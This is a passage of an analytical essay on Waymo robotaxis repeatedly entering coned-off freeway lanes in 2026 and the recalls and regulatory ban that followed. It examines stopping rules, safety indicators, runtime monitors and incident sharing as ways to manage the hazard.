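| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
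| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

Press figures differ slightly from these. Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, gives 13 incidents and about 4,000 vehicles for the spring. Waymo counted six events in Phoenix and seven vehicles in the Bay Area. With the 11 autumn entries, the total is at least 24.

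Sources also give different dates for the last entries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* places three entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. These are probably the three that Waymo dated to 9 November, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported on 17 November that they had happened the week before. If the later date is correct, the cars entered the lanes three days after Waymo's 6 November software update, which was meant to prevent such entries.

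A day after those entries, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the company's driverless freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

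One of the November recalls, 26E086, concerns the closed lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

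Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology and pointed to its low rate of serious crashes. The 24 entries without an injury are reassuring but too few to show that the risk to road workers is low. Even if all 24 were independent, by the rule of three the injury rate could be as high as about one in eight entries.

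### Why the entries came back

When a hazard returns after a fix, engineers may have misdiagnosed the cause, corrected the right cause in too few situations, or run into a different cause of the same hazard. Each explanation requires different work. Engineers have to restart the investigation after a misdiagnosis, but they may only need to extend a fix that was too narrow.

The record best supports the explanation that Waymo's fix between April and May was too narrow. After the Phoenix events, Waymo improved how its operations handled freeway closures, but cars in the Bay Area still left an open lane and drove between cones.

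A different cause may have contributed to the May events. Waymo reported that the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For example, a car might move away from a slow lorry into a coned-off lane because the software ranks the lorry as the greater danger. Waymo had not mentioned wrongly ranked hazards in the Phoenix cases. But it did not disclose how many of the seven cars made each mistake, and the cause field in the recall report appears blank.

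The June remedy was much broader. In the first version of its NHTSA filing, Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and operational protocols. The July version lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and lower speed when a car detects it may be in one. It also lists operational changes for planned closures and more scope for remote assistance.

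Cars still entered coned-off lanes in November, so the remedy at least covered too few cases. We can't tell from the public record whether Waymo had also misdiagnosed the problem. The defect description Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, could fit either explanation.

The later entries may also have had a new cause. The June recall covered only fifth-generation driving systems, because Waymo's other systems could not yet drive on freeways without a person. The November recall also includes the sixth generation, so some of the later entries may have involved a system that never needed the June remedy or never received an equivalent one. A later software release could also have undone part of the fix.

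Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by replaying the November recordings and giving the planning software a correct map of the closed lane. If the software still steered the car into the lane, the ranking of hazards would be at fault. If it kept the car out, recognition would be the more likely problem. Engineers could then run the original June software on the same recordings to see whether a later release had changed the result.

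Even if no car entered a closed lane in the 98 days between 25 June and 1 October, that would be only weak evidence that the remedy worked. In the six months before the recall, Waymo listed entries on three dates, or about one every two months. At that rate, there would be about a 20 per cent chance of no entries in 98 days even if the remedy had done nothing. The chance would be higher if the cars drove fewer freeway miles while service resumed.

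### Staged release and stopping rules

In a staged release, a company introduces new software or a new service on a small part of its fleet, watches the results and expands in steps. A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will halt the expansion.

Running fewer cars on the freeway helps largely because fewer can fail before anyone can react. Suppose the software enters a certain closed lane on one pass in 50. If 350 cars pass the lane in a night, seven will enter it on average. If only 35 pass, the average falls to 0.7. However, flaws also take longer to find, because there is about a 50 per cent chance that none of the 35 cars will enter the lane and reveal the problem.

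In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without releasing it in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company later introduced staged deployment for updates of that kind.

Waymo expands in stages, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, Paoletto reported. California also requires a company to get the DMV's approval before it expands the area in which it deploys driverless cars, according to a letter from the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). These stages did not prevent the closed-lane entries, which is evidence against relying on stages alone, though nobody can tell how many other problems they caught.

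A stricter rule that halted freeway driving within a day of any entry into a closed lane might have kept the cars off the freeway on 19 April. This assumes that Waymo knew about the 11 April event in time, and the filing does not give the date when it found out.

The company also needs a rule for restarting service. If entries had been occurring every two months on average at full service, the company would need six months of full service without an entry to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all. At a tenth of full service, it would need five years, which is longer than any robotaxi company is likely to wait.

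Closed lanes are much easier to find than most rare situations. Road agencies publish many closures in advance, so a company can send test cars to them with a trained specialist behind the wheel. If the software fails on one pass in 50, 150 varied test passes have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. This testing takes staff time and puts road workers at some risk, because a specialist can fail to intervene, as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

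### Turning an assumption into an indicator

A safety case contains many claims that could become false after release. UL 4600, a standard Koopman helped write for the safety cases of autonomous products, asks companies to monitor such claims with safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has to re-examine the claim.

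The claim "the vehicle recognises closed lanes" is too vague to monitor, because a car could recognise a closed lane and still enter it. A better version is "the vehicle enters a closed freeway lane on no more than one pass in 10,000". A pass is one car driving by one closure, and the car counts as entering if any part of it crosses the line of cones or barriers without an instruction from police or road workers.

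The company cannot rely only on the driving software to count passes, because a car that fails to recognise a closure will also fail to count it. The company could compare its cars' routes with road agencies' closure notices, and have people review a random sample of video for closures missing from the notices.

Suppose the fleet makes 500 passes a week. If the claim is true, there should be no more than 0.2 entries in four weeks on average. The chance of two or more would be under 2 per cent. If the real rate were one in 500, there would be four entries on average and a 91 per cent chance of at least two. A second entry within four weeks is therefore a reasonable trigger for stopping:

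| Measurement | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Entries into closed lanes | One | Take cars off that stretch of freeway the same day and start a review |
| Entries into closed lanes | Two within four weeks | Suspend driverless freeway trips and reopen the safety case |
| Closures recognised less than five seconds before the first cone | More than 3 in a weekly sample of 300 | Hold back the next software release and find the cause |

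The last row gives an earlier warning. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so late recognition leaves little room to change lanes smoothly. Late recognition will probably be much more common than an entry, so engineers can detect a decline before a car drives among road workers.

In the autumn of 2026, this rule would have suspended freeway trips by 6 November at the latest, before the three entries of 9 November. This is weak evidence that the rule works, because the numbers are invented and it is easy to choose a good threshold after the event. The 2 per cent chance of a false alarm holds only if entries are independent. Cars that share software tend to fail together, which would make a false alarm somewhat more likely.

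There is little public evidence on whether such indicators prevent accidents, since driverless-car companies rarely publish them. Airlines offer some support, as they routinely search flight recordings for crash precursors such as unstable landing approaches. The main drawbacks are the staff needed to check recordings and the service lost to false alarms. A company may also be tempted to loosen a threshold when crossing it would be expensive, which is a reason to give the regulator a copy of the thresholds before release.

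Indicators check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. To find unlisted hazards, the company also needs a log of events that none of its indicators anticipated. Each entry should lead to a new line in the hazard analysis, and usually to a new indicator.

### Runtime monitors

An indicator helps engineers decide what to do over days or weeks, while a runtime monitor acts as the machine moves. The monitor is a separate, usually simpler program that checks a condition many times a second and intervenes when it fails. For closed lanes, it could compare the car's planned path with any row of cones and with published closures, then block a path that crosses either.

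Automatic emergency braking is a familiar and well-supported example. IIHS found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. Uber's software failed to prevent the Tempe crash, but in most of Volvo's simulations of it, Volvo's own braking system avoided the collision.

A monitor for closed lanes would be harder to build, because it would have to interpret signs, cones and police vehicles as well as measure distances. It would also need its own way of detecting them, because if it used the same neural network as the driving software, both would fail whenever that network missed a row of cones.

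The monitor's main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a car would enter a closed lane once every 100,000 freeway miles, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these entries but raises a false alarm every 10,000 miles. It would produce about 11 false alarms for every entry it prevented. If each alarm caused hard braking in fast traffic, the monitor could easily do more harm than good. A gentler response, such as staying in the present lane and slowing down, would be safer but might sometimes come too late.

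The June remedy included a response of this kind, since cars were to slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down can make a collision less severe after the car has failed to stay out of the zone. It doesn't help if the software doesn't detect that the car is in one, which was one of the faults Waymo had described.

### Narrower operating conditions

Keeping cars off freeways works whatever the cause of the failure, as keeping them away from school buses would have in Austin. A restriction is therefore the most dependable of these measures during an investigation. In June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) recorded the freeway restriction as Waymo's interim measure before the remedy was ready.

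Partial restrictions disrupt less service but are less dependable. A company could avoid only the freeways with planned closures, or stop freeway trips at night, when road agencies often schedule construction. Under either measure, the cars could still encounter emergency repairs or a police officer slowing traffic without warning. Waymo's restriction for flooded roads had a similar weakness because it relied on weather warnings that could come too late.

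Under a full restriction, passengers lose time and the company loses revenue. Safety may also suffer. American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so sending human drivers onto surface streets would probably cause more deaths. The effect for Waymo is less clear, because its cars have a strong safety record on surface streets and there is no comparable published record for freeways.

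### Sharing incidents between companies

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The accident led to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

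The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and the government analyse safety data together, reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so sharing incidents does not explain the whole decline. The decline is still the best evidence that competitors can learn from one another's near misses.

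Robotaxi companies could exchange descriptions of situations their cars handled badly, even though their software differs. After reading Waymo's recall 26E035, a competitor could test whether its own cars would drive between cones to avoid a slow vehicle. It could not copy Waymo's fix, but it could add the situation to its hazard analysis. The public filing is of limited use for this because it omits the spacing of the cones, the speed of the cars and the hazard they were avoiding, details that would let another company build a realistic simulation.

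Companies may withhold such details because a description could help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer, and because preparing it takes work. A shared database that removes company names and exact locations would reduce the legal risk, but there are so few robotaxi operators that readers could often guess which company was involved.

### Exposing the public to unknown hazards

If driving has the heavy tail of rare situations that Koopman suspects, some hazards will probably appear only in service, however much a company tests. Anyone who supports deployment therefore has to accept that some hazards will be discovered by exposing the public to them, and the dispute is about when this is fair.

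Waymo's best defence is that holding back safer cars until every unexpected failure is known would leave more people hurt. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents the company's crash record alongside California's finding of an imminent hazard. Both can be true because a low average crash rate can hide one dangerous situation. The comparison of 127 million driverless miles with human driving also leaves out freeways, so it only weakly supports resuming freeway service.

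Critics can object that the people who bear the risk are often not those who benefit. A robotaxi passenger chooses to ride, but a road worker behind a row of cones has not agreed to help test the vehicle and gains little from the passenger's faster trip. Drug trials face a similar problem, but their participants give consent and an independent board can stop the trial.

Road workers have not consented to the risk from human drivers either, so consent alone cannot settle the matter. About 900 people die each year in American road construction zones, most of them drivers and passengers. If robotaxis entered closed lanes less often than human drivers do, replacing human drivers with them would make the workers safer. To test whether they do, researchers would need to count how often robotaxis and human drivers enter a closed lane per closure passed.

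The need to learn from deployment is a reasonable defence of the first entry in Phoenix, if a competent search before release would not have found the problem. It is a much weaker defence of the autumn entries, because Waymo knew about the hazard by then and could have studied it at published closures with specialists riding in the cars. Continued driverless service exposed workers to a known hazard, and the company had to justify that exposure by the benefits of the service and by evidence that its fix worked.

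An outside body should therefore have a say in when service resumes. California's ban gives the DMV that role, but the ban came only after at least 24 entries across two states. A regulator should also not impose a long ban for every harmless event, because companies would have less reason to look for such events or disclose them. It could agree on thresholds with the company before service begins, and show them to the road crews whose safety depends on them.
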